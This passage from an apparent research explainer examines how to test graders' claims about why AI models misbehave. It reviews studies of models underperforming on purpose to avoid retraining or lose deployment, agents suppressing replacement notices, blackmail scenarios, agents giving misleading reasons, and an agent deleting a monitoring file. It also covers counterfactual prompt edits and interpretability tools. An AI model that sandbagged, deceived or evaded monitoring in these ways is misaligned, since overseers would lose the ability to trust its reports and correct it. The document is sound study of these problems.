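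R1's chain of thought was full of uncertainty about what the user wanted, and R1 sometimes decided that it was supposed to score badly. Confusion could therefore explain behaviour that looked like an attempt to avoid the consequences. To test this, Singh and colleagues tried to remove the confusion without telling the models to do their best. In one version, they deleted a sentence about finding out whether the model could be deployed, marked the threat as a comment for developers, and made the document longer. In another, they moved the threat to a change log, with a note that the policy still applied but that models weren't supposed to see it. The rates fell to as little as 4.2% for R1 and to zero for o3. Singh and colleagues concluded that confusion explained nearly all of the underperformance in both models.

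Bronson Schoen, who worked on the original study and on a later one, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, objected to the conclusion about o3. The later study varied the consequences of a high score. o3 underperformed when it stood to lose deployment or abilities, but not under control consequences. A model that was merely confused about the instructions should have underperformed under those too.

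One of the forensics researchers replied that the prompt opened with a sentence about deployment, which clashed only with consequences that were also about deployment, so the confusion could be specific to those consequences. Schoen then produced results from prompts without that sentence. In many of these, o3 still underperformed when it stood to lose deployment or abilities, and still did not underperform significantly under the control consequences. The researcher accepted that this answered his point. He had already withdrawn the strong wording about o3, saying that the evidence from their version of the test was consistent with confusion but far from proving it. He stood by the conclusion about R1.

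They disagreed about how much the removal experiment showed. Schoen suspects that some change to the prompt will make almost any misbehaviour disappear, so an investigator who accepts such changes as proof of confusion could excuse anything. The reply was that these edits targeted only the confusion, and that the researchers had developed them on R1 and then applied them to o3 without further tuning. This answers the concern that the researchers kept changing the prompt until they got the result they wanted, but it doesn't settle whether a misbehaviour that disappears after such an edit was caused by confusion.

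Both sets of results could be right. Suppose o3 would rather avoid retraining, but acts on that preference only when it can read its instructions as allowing it to. Removing the ambiguity would then bring the rate to zero, as Singh and colleagues found, and so would replacing the threat with something harmless, as Schoen found. An experiment that removes a factor shows whether the behaviour needed that factor, but not whether the factor was enough to produce the behaviour without a motive.

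One result for R1 is open to the same doubt. When Singh and colleagues added a sentence saying that they wanted to measure its maximum ability, R1 still underperformed in 34.9% of runs. In some of these runs, it acknowledged the sentence but reasoned its way to underperforming anyway. They take this as a sign that the edit hadn't cleared up R1's confusion. It could also mean that R1 wanted to be deployed and was looking for an excuse. The results of their other edits support confusion as the explanation, but Schoen warns that models often convince themselves that the user wants what they are about to do.

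Schoen argues only that avoiding the consequences explains some of o3's behaviour. His objection matters more for the method, since someone who had read only the forensics results would have concluded that o3 was confused. Most of these investigations have ended with a milder explanation than the behaviour suggested. Until the same methods have been tried on more models already known to have bad intentions, it's hard to say how often they would miss those intentions.

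### Looking for strategy in many places at once

Results from a single environment depend heavily on the particular prompt someone wrote for it. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, instead tested 23 models in 11 environments where a model could do something unsanctioned, such as suppressing a message recommending that the model be replaced. The study varied 12 factors independently and collected more than 600,000 samples.

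Six of the factors were strategic, meaning that they should matter to a model that was pursuing a goal. Examples are whether the model is under threat, whether people will review its actions, and whether the unsanctioned action would work. The other six were non-strategic, and included the date, irrelevant filler, and explicit instructions to avoid misbehaviour. To measure the effects, they fitted the formula

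$$\Pr(\text{unsanctioned action}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-b - c_1(F_1) - \dots - c_{12}(F_{12})\big)},$$

where $b$ is a baseline for the model and environment, and $c_i(F_i)$ is the effect of factor $i$ at its current setting. The effects act on the odds of misbehaviour, so a rise from 1% to 2% counts about as much as a rise from 33% to 50%. Measured this way, the move to Sweden in the stripped-down version of Kimi's task was a bigger effect than removing the ethical content from the full version. It cut the odds of whistleblowing by a factor of 7.6, compared with 3.4. Because the formula simply adds the effects together, though, it can't represent a factor like the country, which matters much more once other reasons have gone.

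Strategic and non-strategic factors explained the behaviour about equally well. Strategic factors didn't become more important overall in more capable models, though there was some evidence that these models respond more strongly to a conflict between their goal and what people want. The non-strategic factors include instructions about misbehaviour and about acting independently, which had some of the largest effects and ought to influence a well-behaved model, so the result doesn't mean that half of the behaviour is noise. Järviniemi and colleagues also admit that their division of the factors is a judgement call.

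Järviniemi and colleagues warn persuasively about a problem in this kind of research, which they call circular analysis. Suppose researchers put a model under threat and it behaves well. They adjust the scenario until it misbehaves, then remove the threat and see less misbehaviour. This doesn't show that the threat was the cause, because the researchers chose the scenario for producing misbehaviour under threat, and almost any change to it would probably have lowered the rate. To reduce this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues adjusted their environments using random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models.

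The original blackmail scenario was adjusted in this way, as its creators acknowledge. Part of the fall from 86% to 18% might therefore reflect how finely tuned the scenario was, and not only how the model interpreted the deleted instruction.

### What kind of evidence does a motive need?

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers attributed too many human traits to their animals and relied on striking anecdotes. Summerfield and colleagues see the same habits in studies of scheming, along with too few clear hypotheses and control conditions.

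Gupta and colleagues turn this sort of criticism into a standard. They distinguish three levels of evidence by what each allows a researcher to claim:

- Behavioural evidence supports the claim that a model does something at a certain rate, in a given setting and by a given grader's criteria.
- Functional evidence supports the claim that the behaviour reliably has a harmful effect, such as misleading people, across different prompts and users. If the effect is on people, the study normally has to involve people.
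- Causal-mechanistic evidence supports a claim about why the behaviour happens. It requires interventions and tests of other explanations.

These names differ from the terms used so far for explanations. The link between parameter names and Gemma's error about randomNum is a behavioural explanation, but Gupta and colleagues would class the renaming experiments behind it as causal-mechanistic evidence. They allow the cause to be a condition in the prompt as well as something inside the model.

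By this standard, a grader that flags a transcript and calls the agent "deceptive" is making a causal claim, but it has provided only one observation towards a behavioural one. Gupta and colleagues recommend weakening such conclusions to match the evidence. Kimi K2.5's whistleblowing rate of 65% is behavioural evidence. The edits to the company's files provide causal evidence about how the prompt's content affects behaviour, but they support a claim about motive only to the extent that each edit removed one reason and nothing else.

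Even the measured rate of misbehaviour depends on the grader. Gupta and colleagues studied responses from models with signs of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave more widely. They scored the same responses with different versions of the grader and different rules about whether a score exactly on the threshold counts, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B only on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and the grader still counted 5.88% of its coherent responses as misaligned. A rate of a few percent could therefore come from the choice of grader or a side effect of the training, without any new goal in the model.

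Waiting for better evidence can be dangerous, however. Industries used calls for more research to delay rules on tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harm was clear. Gupta and colleagues accept this, and think that behavioural evidence is enough to justify monitoring a model or investigating further. They object only to describing uncertain evidence as conclusive. This seems right for graders as well. If a grader flags a deleted monitoring file, that should prompt action straight away, whether or not anyone believes the rationale's account of the motive.

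### Motive words as tools for prediction

Some researchers know these criticisms and still use the vocabulary. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) studied AI agents that assign work on behalf of employees in a simulated company. Two employees have privately refused to work with a colleague who harassed them, but one of them must work with that colleague, and another agent keeps asking for reasons. An agent that keeps refusing on its employee's behalf can tell the truth and betray a confidence, refuse to explain and block the plan, or give a misleading reason. Of 135 agents that kept refusing, 107 gave a misleading reason.

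The researchers define "deception" in a way that doesn't depend on intent. An agent deceives if it systematically tries to make another agent believe something false. Their grader, GPT-6.1 Sol, first reads the record without the agent's reasoning, and it can call a claim false only if something the agent had already read contradicts it. In a separate pass, it checks whether the agent acknowledged the problem in its reasoning before sending the message. Another reader can therefore check the label "deceptive" against the record.

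The separate pass is useful because the agents rarely described their behaviour as deception. Many noted the evidence against a claim, called the claim a stretch, and then justified it as a fair way to put things. According to Taraz and colleagues, a monitor that looked only for a stated intention to deceive would miss most of these cases.

Taraz and colleagues defend motive words with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means treating something as having beliefs and goals because doing so helps to predict it. Someone who reads the first half of a run and concludes that Alice's agent wants to keep her away from her colleague can predict the second half much better than someone who doesn't. The researchers make no claim about whether the agent has the mental states that the same words would describe in a person. Model forensics similarly uses motives as simple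 factors that help to explain behaviour across a range of situations.

This is a good defence of motive words, but it sets a demanding test for a grader's rationale. Rival motives often predict the same behaviour for the rest of a run. "R1 opposes weapons" and "R1 wants to be consistent with itself" both predict that R1 will conceal a previous instance's tampering, and their predictions differ only when someone else does the tampering. When a grader names a motive after reading one transcript, usually no one has tested it against a rival in this way.

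Some behaviour may not fit any short description of a motive. Singh and colleagues also ran the test with the tampered questions on DeepSeek v3.2, using different combinations of note author and reason for tampering. The author the model was most willing to cover for depended on the reason. Even after seeing those results, the researchers would have little confidence predicting what the model would do with a new combination.

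## How can a causal claim in a rationale be tested from outside the model?

Claims about motives are hard to test because a motive is supposed to explain behaviour across many situations. A grader often makes a simpler claim, for example that a response went wrong because of an ambiguous instruction or a misleading name. Anyone who can run the graded model can test such a claim by changing the suspected cause and sampling new responses.

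### From a sentence to an experiment

This only works if the sentence implies that something could have gone differently. "The model was careless" names nothing that an experimenter could change. "The parameter names misled the model" does, and it can become a prediction: if max and min had neutral names, the error would become rarer. The test has five steps:

1. Write a yes/no question that identifies the behaviour in a single response, and don't change it afterwards.
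2. Write the edit, which should change the feature named in the claim and as little else as possible.
3. Write a control edit, which alters a similar amount of text but leaves that feature alone.
4. Sample many responses to the original prompt and to both edited prompts, with the same settings.
5. Apply the question to every response and compare the rates.

A grader suits the last step because it has to judge only what a response contains, not why the model wrote it. For randomNum, Karvonen and colleagues had a language model check whether each response put the top of the range at or near max. Responses that gave no range counted as "no". An edit that merely led Gemma to leave out the range would therefore have seemed to fix the error, so it helps to count correct ranges as well as errors.

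Karvonen and colleagues turn each edit into a claim that the edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They label the claim true if the rate moved by at least 50 points and false if it moved by at most 15, and they discard results in between. A language model that hasn't seen the results describes each edit, so the description can't reveal whether the claim is true.

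### What 30 responses can show

Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses to the original prompt and in 1 of 30 after the renaming. The fall is

$$\frac{26}{30} - \frac{1}{30} \approx 0.83,$$

or 83 percentage points. With $p_0$ and $p_1$ for the two rates and $n$ for the number of responses to each version, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n} + \frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}} \approx 0.07.$$

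An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 70 to 97 points. This formula is unreliable when a rate is close to 0 or 1, as it is here. Newcombe's method, which is more reliable for such rates, gives about 62 to 92 points, so the effect is large by either method.

Smaller effects take more responses to detect. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) applies the same procedure to Qwen3.6-27B with 10 responses per version. If an edit lowered a rate from 80% to 30%, the approximate interval for the drop would run from 12 to 88 points with 10 responses per version and from 28 to 72 with 30. Ten may be enough for training data, where a few wrong labels do little harm, but it's weak evidence about a single case. For a rare behaviour, an experimenter would need well over a hundred responses to each version to have an 80% chance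 of detecting a fall from 10% to 2%. Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem by investigating only behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time.

The 83-point drop from the original prompt to the neutral names includes any effect of renaming itself. Another edit can serve as a control, because it also renames the parameters but uses "upper" and "lower", which still suggest limits. With those names, Gemma made the error in about 57% of responses. The neutral names lowered the rate by a further 53 points, with an approximate interval of 34 to 72, which is a more cautious estimate of what the suggestion of limits contributes. The other 30 points could come from renaming, or from "max" and "min" suggesting limits more strongly than "upper" and "lower" do. Renaming an unrelated variable in the script would help to tell these explanations apart.

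### When any edit changes the answer

Without a control, an experimenter can mistake a model's general instability for the effect of a specific change. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave 919 medical exam questions about patients to DeepSeek-R1. The model changed its answer in 14.9% of cases when they swapped the patient's gender, and in 14.1% when, as a control, they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence. The difference of 0.8 percentage points has a margin of error of roughly 3 points either way, so gender may have a small effect, but this comparison doesn't show one.

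For their main control, Yang and colleagues have a language model paraphrase the prompt while changing about the same proportion of its tokens as the targeted edit does. They then calculate, for each prompt $i$,

$$\Delta_i = d(p_i, p_i') - d(p_i, p_i''),$$

where $p_i$ is the original prompt, $p_i'$ the targeted edit and $p_i''$ the paraphrase, and $d$ measures how far apart the model's answer probabilities are for two prompts. If the average of $\Delta_i$ is reliably above zero, the targeted edit does more than a paraphrase would. Probabilities can reveal effects that a count of changed answers misses. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the model's behaviour has changed, but its most likely answer is still "yes".

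An earlier study reported that medical advice from language models was sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. When Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis with their control, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. If each test used the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about six. Even with the control, they still found a clear gender bias in a task where models inferred people's occupations from short biographies. The bias was small but consistently in one direction, whereas random instability would move answers both ways.

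Some behaviours are too unstable for a single edit to be informative. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a story whose main character changes from Sarah to Anna after minor changes to the prompt. To exclude such cases, they described each edit by its intent, had an agent redo it in its own words, and dropped the roughly 10% of claims that failed to reproduce. Repeating the test also helps when an investigator tries 15 edits and reports the one with the biggest effect. The size of that effect is probably partly due to luck, so the chosen edit needs to be tested again on a fresh set of responses.

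### Edits that change several things

Yang and colleagues argue that every edit to a prompt is a compound treatment, because it changes the wording along with the feature of interest. Some edits also combine two features that an experimenter could separate. In *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, the main edit changes both the patient's gender and first name, and two further edits change them separately. One turns "Keisha, 59-year-old female" into a male patient called Keisha, and the other changes only the name, from Keisha to Aaliyah. The audit also ran 500 cases twice without any edit, to measure how often the answer changes by itself.

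However, a male patient called Keisha is unusual, and the model might react to the odd combination instead of the gender. The best protection is to make the same change in several ways. Gemma's error, for example, also largely disappeared when the parameters were called "multiplier" and "offset", so the result doesn't depend on the letters a and b. But those names hint at the correct arithmetic, so they are a less clean test than a and b.

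Even careful investigators accidentally write edits that change more than one factor, especially in long prompts. Karvonen and colleagues used a language model to check for such edits, and removed about 10% of the remaining claims for that reason.

### Causes that hide one another

Removing one cause at a time can miss real causes, as with Kimi K2.5's reasons for warning investors. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studies an exact version of this problem in rule systems that approve or deny requests. In one example, a family applying for public housing in the United States has assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home. Either fact is enough for a denial. Gemma-4-12B correctly explains that the assets are too high, but if the family reduces them and reapplies, it is still denied.

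In systems with independent rules, removing one reason for a decision often leaves the decision unchanged. In six of the seven such systems that Arunkumar examined, removing a single reason almost never reversed a denial that had two or more.

An investigator can test suspected causes together as well as separately. Two causes require four versions of the prompt, one with both causes, two with only one of them, and one with neither. If the behaviour becomes rare only in the version with neither, either cause is enough by itself. Each additional cause doubles the number of versions, so five causes would require 32, and the investigator usually has to choose which combinations to try.

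Gemma's error, by contrast, mostly required both names. Renaming only max reduced the error rate by about 70 percentage points, and renaming only min reduced it by about 80. Together these reductions come to about 150 points, more than the original error rate of 87%, so the error can't be divided into a percentage caused by each name.

### How to word the result

An evaluation report should describe the edit and the rates, then draw a conclusion no wider than the test. For Gemma's error, it could say:

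Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of randomNum in 26 of 30 responses to the original prompt. When we renamed max and min to a and b, it did so in 1 of 30, a fall of 83 percentage points (approximate 95% interval 70 to 97). With the names upper and lower, the error rate was about 57%. On this prompt, names that suggest limits make the error much more common. We have not tested other scripts or examined the model's internal computation.

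This wording makes no claim about how Gemma processed the names, or about similar errors in other programs.

The report can include a grader's explanation that nobody has tested, as long as it says the explanation is untested. For the deleted monitoring file, it might say: "The agent deleted the file without permission. The grader suggested that the agent was trying to escape oversight, but we have not tested this explanation."

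If removing an instruction makes no detectable difference, it is safer to report that than to say the instruction played no part, because another cause may have been enough to produce the behaviour without it. The report should also give the confidence interval, since a test with ten responses per version could easily miss a 20-point fall in how often the behaviour occurs.

### Explanations as predictions

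A single edit tests one consequence of an explanation, but most explanations have many. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proposed judging an explanation by its counterfactual simulatability, which is how well people can use it to predict the model's answers to related questions. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and gives the explanation that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about how the model answers such questions.

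In a more realistic example, GPT-4 said that it would be hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because Morocco is a mainly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say the same about pork belly, but it said that pork belly wouldn't be hard to find. The explanation was coherent and factually accurate, so a grader could well have approved it.

Chen and colleagues had a language model write related questions, and people judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each one. They measured precision, the share of implied answers that matched the answers of the model being explained, and generality, which is higher when an explanation applies to a wider variety of questions. On yes/no questions, precision was about 80% for explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and it didn't correlate with how plausible people found the explanations. Training models to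 write explanations that people approve of may therefore not make those explanations better guides to the models' behaviour.

An 80% success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how well people would have predicted the answers with no explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore have language models make each prediction twice, with and without the explanation. Their measure, the normalised simulatability gain, is

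$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

The denominator is the largest improvement possible. With explanations by Claude Opus 4.5, the predictors' accuracy rose from 74.0% to 81.4%, which is 7.4 points out of a possible 26, so the normalised gain is about 28%. A gain of 100% would mean that the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative gain would mean that they made the predictors less accurate overall.

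### What 18 models' explanations were worth

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether someone earns more than $50,000, and explained its answers. Five other models then tried to predict its answers to similar questions, each about a real case from the same dataset that differed from the original in at most two features, such as the patient's age and cholesterol. The study used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets.

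Every model's explanations improved the predictors' accuracy on average, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (a normalised gain of 11.0% to 36.5%). The smallest models' explanations helped least, but beyond a modest size, larger models' explanations were not consistently more helpful. The normalised gain also varied between datasets, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas about self-driving cars to 42.8% on diabetes. On the moral dilemmas, Gemma-3-12B's explanations had a gain of −30.4%, meaning the predictors were less accurate with them than without them.

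Depending on the model, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading about 5% to 15% of the explanations. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue into four men or swerve into four women. It chose to let the car continue. Its explanation was that, with equal numbers, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to make the car swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

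Some of the misleading cases may be due to chance, because a model that varies its answers will sometimes depart from its usual one. Mayne and colleagues' estimates imply that someone who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would still mispredict it about 6% of the time, and 7.4% of that model's explanations were highly misleading. For Gemma-3-27B, the figures are about 3% and 6.2%, so chance is unlikely to explain all the misleading cases.

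The explanations may also have helped partly by making the predictors less likely to predict that an answer would change. Without explanations, they often predicted changes that didn't happen. GPT-OSS-20B made this mistake 35% of the time without an explanation and 18% with one. Mayne and colleagues see this as a useful correction, but an explanation could produce it by making the original answer sound settled, without identifying what the answer depended on. Stronger predictors, which made this mistake less often, gained about 5 points from the explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for the weaker ones.

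### Did an outsider's explanation help as much?

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation produced a higher normalised gain in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. They take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that an outsider lacks.

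Across the families, the outsiders' explanations still produced 88% to 95% of the gain that the models' own explanations did. For the GPT-5 family, the gains were 31.7% and 35.9% respectively. This seems encouraging for graders, which also explain other models' behaviour from the outside. But each outsider had given the same answer as the model it was explaining, so its reasons may well have been similar, whereas a grader that marks a response down usually wouldn't have given that response itself.

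Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage from self-knowledge. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of prompt edits, using records of their own behaviour and of each other's. Each model learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The two studies' results may be compatible, since Mayne and colleagues tested explanations that models wrote without special training and found only a small advantage.

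These gains don't show that an explanation helped produce the answer. In a summary of the work, Mayne and colleagues say they set out to measure whether an explanation describes how the model decides, regardless of whether it affected that particular output. An accurate description is enough for someone who wants to know what the model will do next.

### Different explanations, different readers

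The form of an explanation also affects how much it helps predict a model's answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, asked three small models questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The explanations came either from the model itself or from a program that altered parts of the passage, measured how the answer changed, and reported the most influential sentence or word. The table shows how much each kind improved the share of exactly correct predictions.

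| Explanation | Improvement in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model's chain of thought | 18 to 24 |
| The most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 10 to 17 |
| The model's reason, written after its answer | 3 to 4 |
| The program's evidence, rewritten fluently by a language model | about 2 |
| The most influential word, in a fixed template | −1 to 1 |

Fluent rewriting made the evidence less useful, and the reasons written after the answer also helped little. A grader's rationale is most like those reasons, with the further disadvantage that it was written by a model other than the one being graded.

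The fact that the chains of thought improved predictions isn't good evidence that they revealed causes. Llama's chain of thought raised prediction accuracy by 24 points for its own answers and by about 18 points for the other models' answers, so much of the gain must have come from information about the passage. For example, a chain of thought that mentions that a date isn't in the text helps to predict how any competent model would answer a question about that date.

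Explanations may help people less than they help language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), Hong and Roth asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. With an explanation, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, well within the margin of error, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

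Language models given the same task improved by about 15 or 30 points, depending on their strength, so studies that use them as predictors may overstate how much explanations help people. The results also depended on how the follow-up questions were written. People gained 6 points on questions that included extra background facts, but little or nothing on questions that language models wrote freely. In this study, chains of thought helped the language models no more than reasons written afterwards, which is another reason not to generalise from the table.

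### Can a second grader check an explanation by reading it?

Running edits takes time, so a developer may prefer to have a second grader judge whether the explanation is right. How well this works depends on what the developer asks. Arunkumar had 20 language models explain denials by rule systems like the one for public housing. Because the rules are explicit, a program could calculate whether changing the facts an explanation cited could reverse the decision. Three graders then rated 2,800 of these explanations from 1 to 5 on questions including whether the reasons were correct and whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request approved.

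Arunkumar measured how well each rating picked out the explanations that offered a way to reverse the decision. The measure is again AUROC, here the chance that such an explanation gets a higher rating than one that offers no way to reverse it, with ties counting as half. A grader that gives every explanation a 4 therefore scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

| Grader | Rated 4 or 5 for correct reasons | AUROC, "Are the reasons correct?" | AUROC, "Would the change work?" |
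|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 |

When asked about correctness, the graders approved nearly every explanation. This wasn't necessarily a mistake, since most of the cited reasons were true. But when a denial has several reasons, citing a true one isn't enough to show how to reverse the decision. Among the smaller models' explanations, citing a true reason predicted offering a way to reverse the decision with an AUROC of 0.93 when the denial had one reason, but only 0.49, about chance, when it had more.

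Asking about the outcome worked far better for GPT-6 Luna. On a sample of 700 explanations, it scored 0.97 when it answered that question alone and 0.96 when it answered it along with the others. But even with this question, Qwen3.8-27B was much less reliable than the other two graders, and nobody would have known that without the exact calculation.

The result suggests asking a second grader "If the parameters had neutral names, would Gemma still make this error?" instead of "Is this explanation correct?". But nobody has written down the rules by which Gemma reads parameter names, so the grader's answer would be a forecast, whereas a strong grader can work out a housing decision by applying the housing rules to the changed application. The forecast could help a developer choose which edit to run first. The developer should record it before seeing the new responses, so that the experiment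 also tests the grader.

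## Does looking inside the graded model settle why it acted?

Renaming the parameters of randomNum showed that the names max and min caused Gemma's error, but not how they overrode arithmetic that Gemma had just done correctly. Finding that out would require examining the network's internal computation. Several groups have built tools for this, some of which describe what they find in plain English. So far, the tools have been better at finding information inside a model than at identifying which information led to a particular action. Their descriptions therefore may not record the thinking behind an action, and can't simply replace a grader's guess about it.

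### What a mechanistic explanation needs

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". It answers "Austin". It may have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it may have memorised the answer to sentences like this one. Nobody could tell which from the output. To test the two-step explanation, the researchers did three things:

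1. They located an internal variable, a pattern of activity that seemed to represent Texas.
2. They intervened on it, suppressing the Texas pattern and activating the pattern for California, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The prompt still mentioned Dallas.
3. They checked a prediction. If the answer depended on the Texas pattern, Claude should now name the capital of California, and it answered "Sacramento".

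The evidence is good because the new answer was so specific, whereas an edit that just disrupted the network could have produced almost any word. Other interventions also had the expected effects. When the researchers suppressed the pattern for Dallas, Claude named other state capitals, and when they suppressed a pattern that prompts it to name a capital, it completed the sentence with something else. They also found signs of a shortcut from Dallas to Austin operating alongside the two steps, so the memorisation explanation was partly right too.

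A single neuron in a language model usually takes part in many unrelated tasks. To find the Texas pattern, Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a replacement for parts of the network, built from 30 million "features" that more often correspond to one recognisable concept. They then traced which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. This method is called circuit tracing, and its result is an attribution graph. Because the graph describes the replacement, it is only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers tested that hypothesis by intervening on the original model, and they finalised their labels for the features before doing so.

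### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Circuit tracing also found a clear case of a model misdescribing its own computation. When asked for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95. The graph shows two parallel pathways. One roughly estimates the total, ending in a feature for sums near 92. The other handles only the last digits, using a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, the rough estimate and the last digit give 95.

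When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The part about the ones is close to what the graph shows, but the graph shows a rough estimate instead of a carry. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to do arithmetic by a separate process that there is no reason to expect it can describe. A grader trained on the same text would probably give the same explanation.

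The researchers tested the last-digit feature in a less obvious setting. It is also active when Claude predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volume numbers start from 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When they replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, Claude predicted 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does.

These examples were selected from the successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of the mechanism. The method treats the network's attention patterns as fixed, so it can miss a step that works by changing them. For this reason, when Claude had to give the opposite of "small" in French, the graph did not show a crucial interaction between the concepts of size and opposite. Some of the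 interventions are also weaker checks than they look, because the technique guarantees that certain internal effects will match the graph. The researchers therefore put most weight on changes in what the model writes.

### Putting activations into words

A developer who wants to know why an agent deleted a file can't usually spend days tracing a circuit. Three quicker tools start from the model's activations at particular words:

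- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a small number of active features from a large learned dictionary. A language model usually writes the label for each feature after looking at passages that activate it.
- An activation oracle is a language model that researchers have trained to answer questions about an activation, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?"
- A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in a few short paragraphs without being asked a question.

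The natural-language autoencoder comes from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two language models. One turns an activation $h$ into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, giving $\hat{h}$. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. With $\bar{h}$ for the average activation, the researchers score the pair by the fraction of variance explained:

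$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}.$$

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

One of their cases shows how this can help diagnosis. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a simple sum with a code tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, which a grader might well call deceptive. The descriptions suggested instead that Claude had worked out the answer while reading the question and had relied on that. They mentioned deception only at the point where Claude gave its answer, which the researchers take as a sign that it had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to mislead. An attribution graph supported the finding that Claude had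 worked out the answer early.

The graph was needed because the descriptions are often wrong. An activation from a text about Korean historical records, for example, may produce a description that names a source the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several neighbouring words. But they could check only claims about the text, because nobody can look up whether a claim about the model's thinking is true.

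Good reconstruction doesn't make a description true either. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Before the main training, the autoencoder normally learns to write descriptions from Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking as it reads a passage. The experimenters asked Claude for false guesses instead. The resulting autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one (0.68 against 0.70), though 99.3% of its claims about the text were implausible. Over 92% of the normal one's claims were also implausible by the end of training. Both versions usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, which may be enough for a decent reconstruction.

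Anthropic's larger autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 is more accurate. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64% of the autoencoder's claims about themes were plausible, compared with 24% of its claims about details. Another weakness of activation oracles is that a question can suggest its own answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording shifted their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction.

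Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method, notes that researchers have to interpret the complex output of older tools such as sparse autoencoders. The new method's plain English descriptions are easier to read, but only because a language model has already done the interpreting, so they need the same kind of test as a grader's rationale.

One such test is to edit the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt in which a line of code rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the description of Opus's activations at the end of the code, changed "reward" to "penalty", and turned both versions back into activations. Adding the difference between the two to Opus's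 own activations made odd answers much more common. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it probably changed something that affected the choice, rather than just making certain words more likely. But the behaviour was fragile and didn't appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

### Finding behaviours that someone planted

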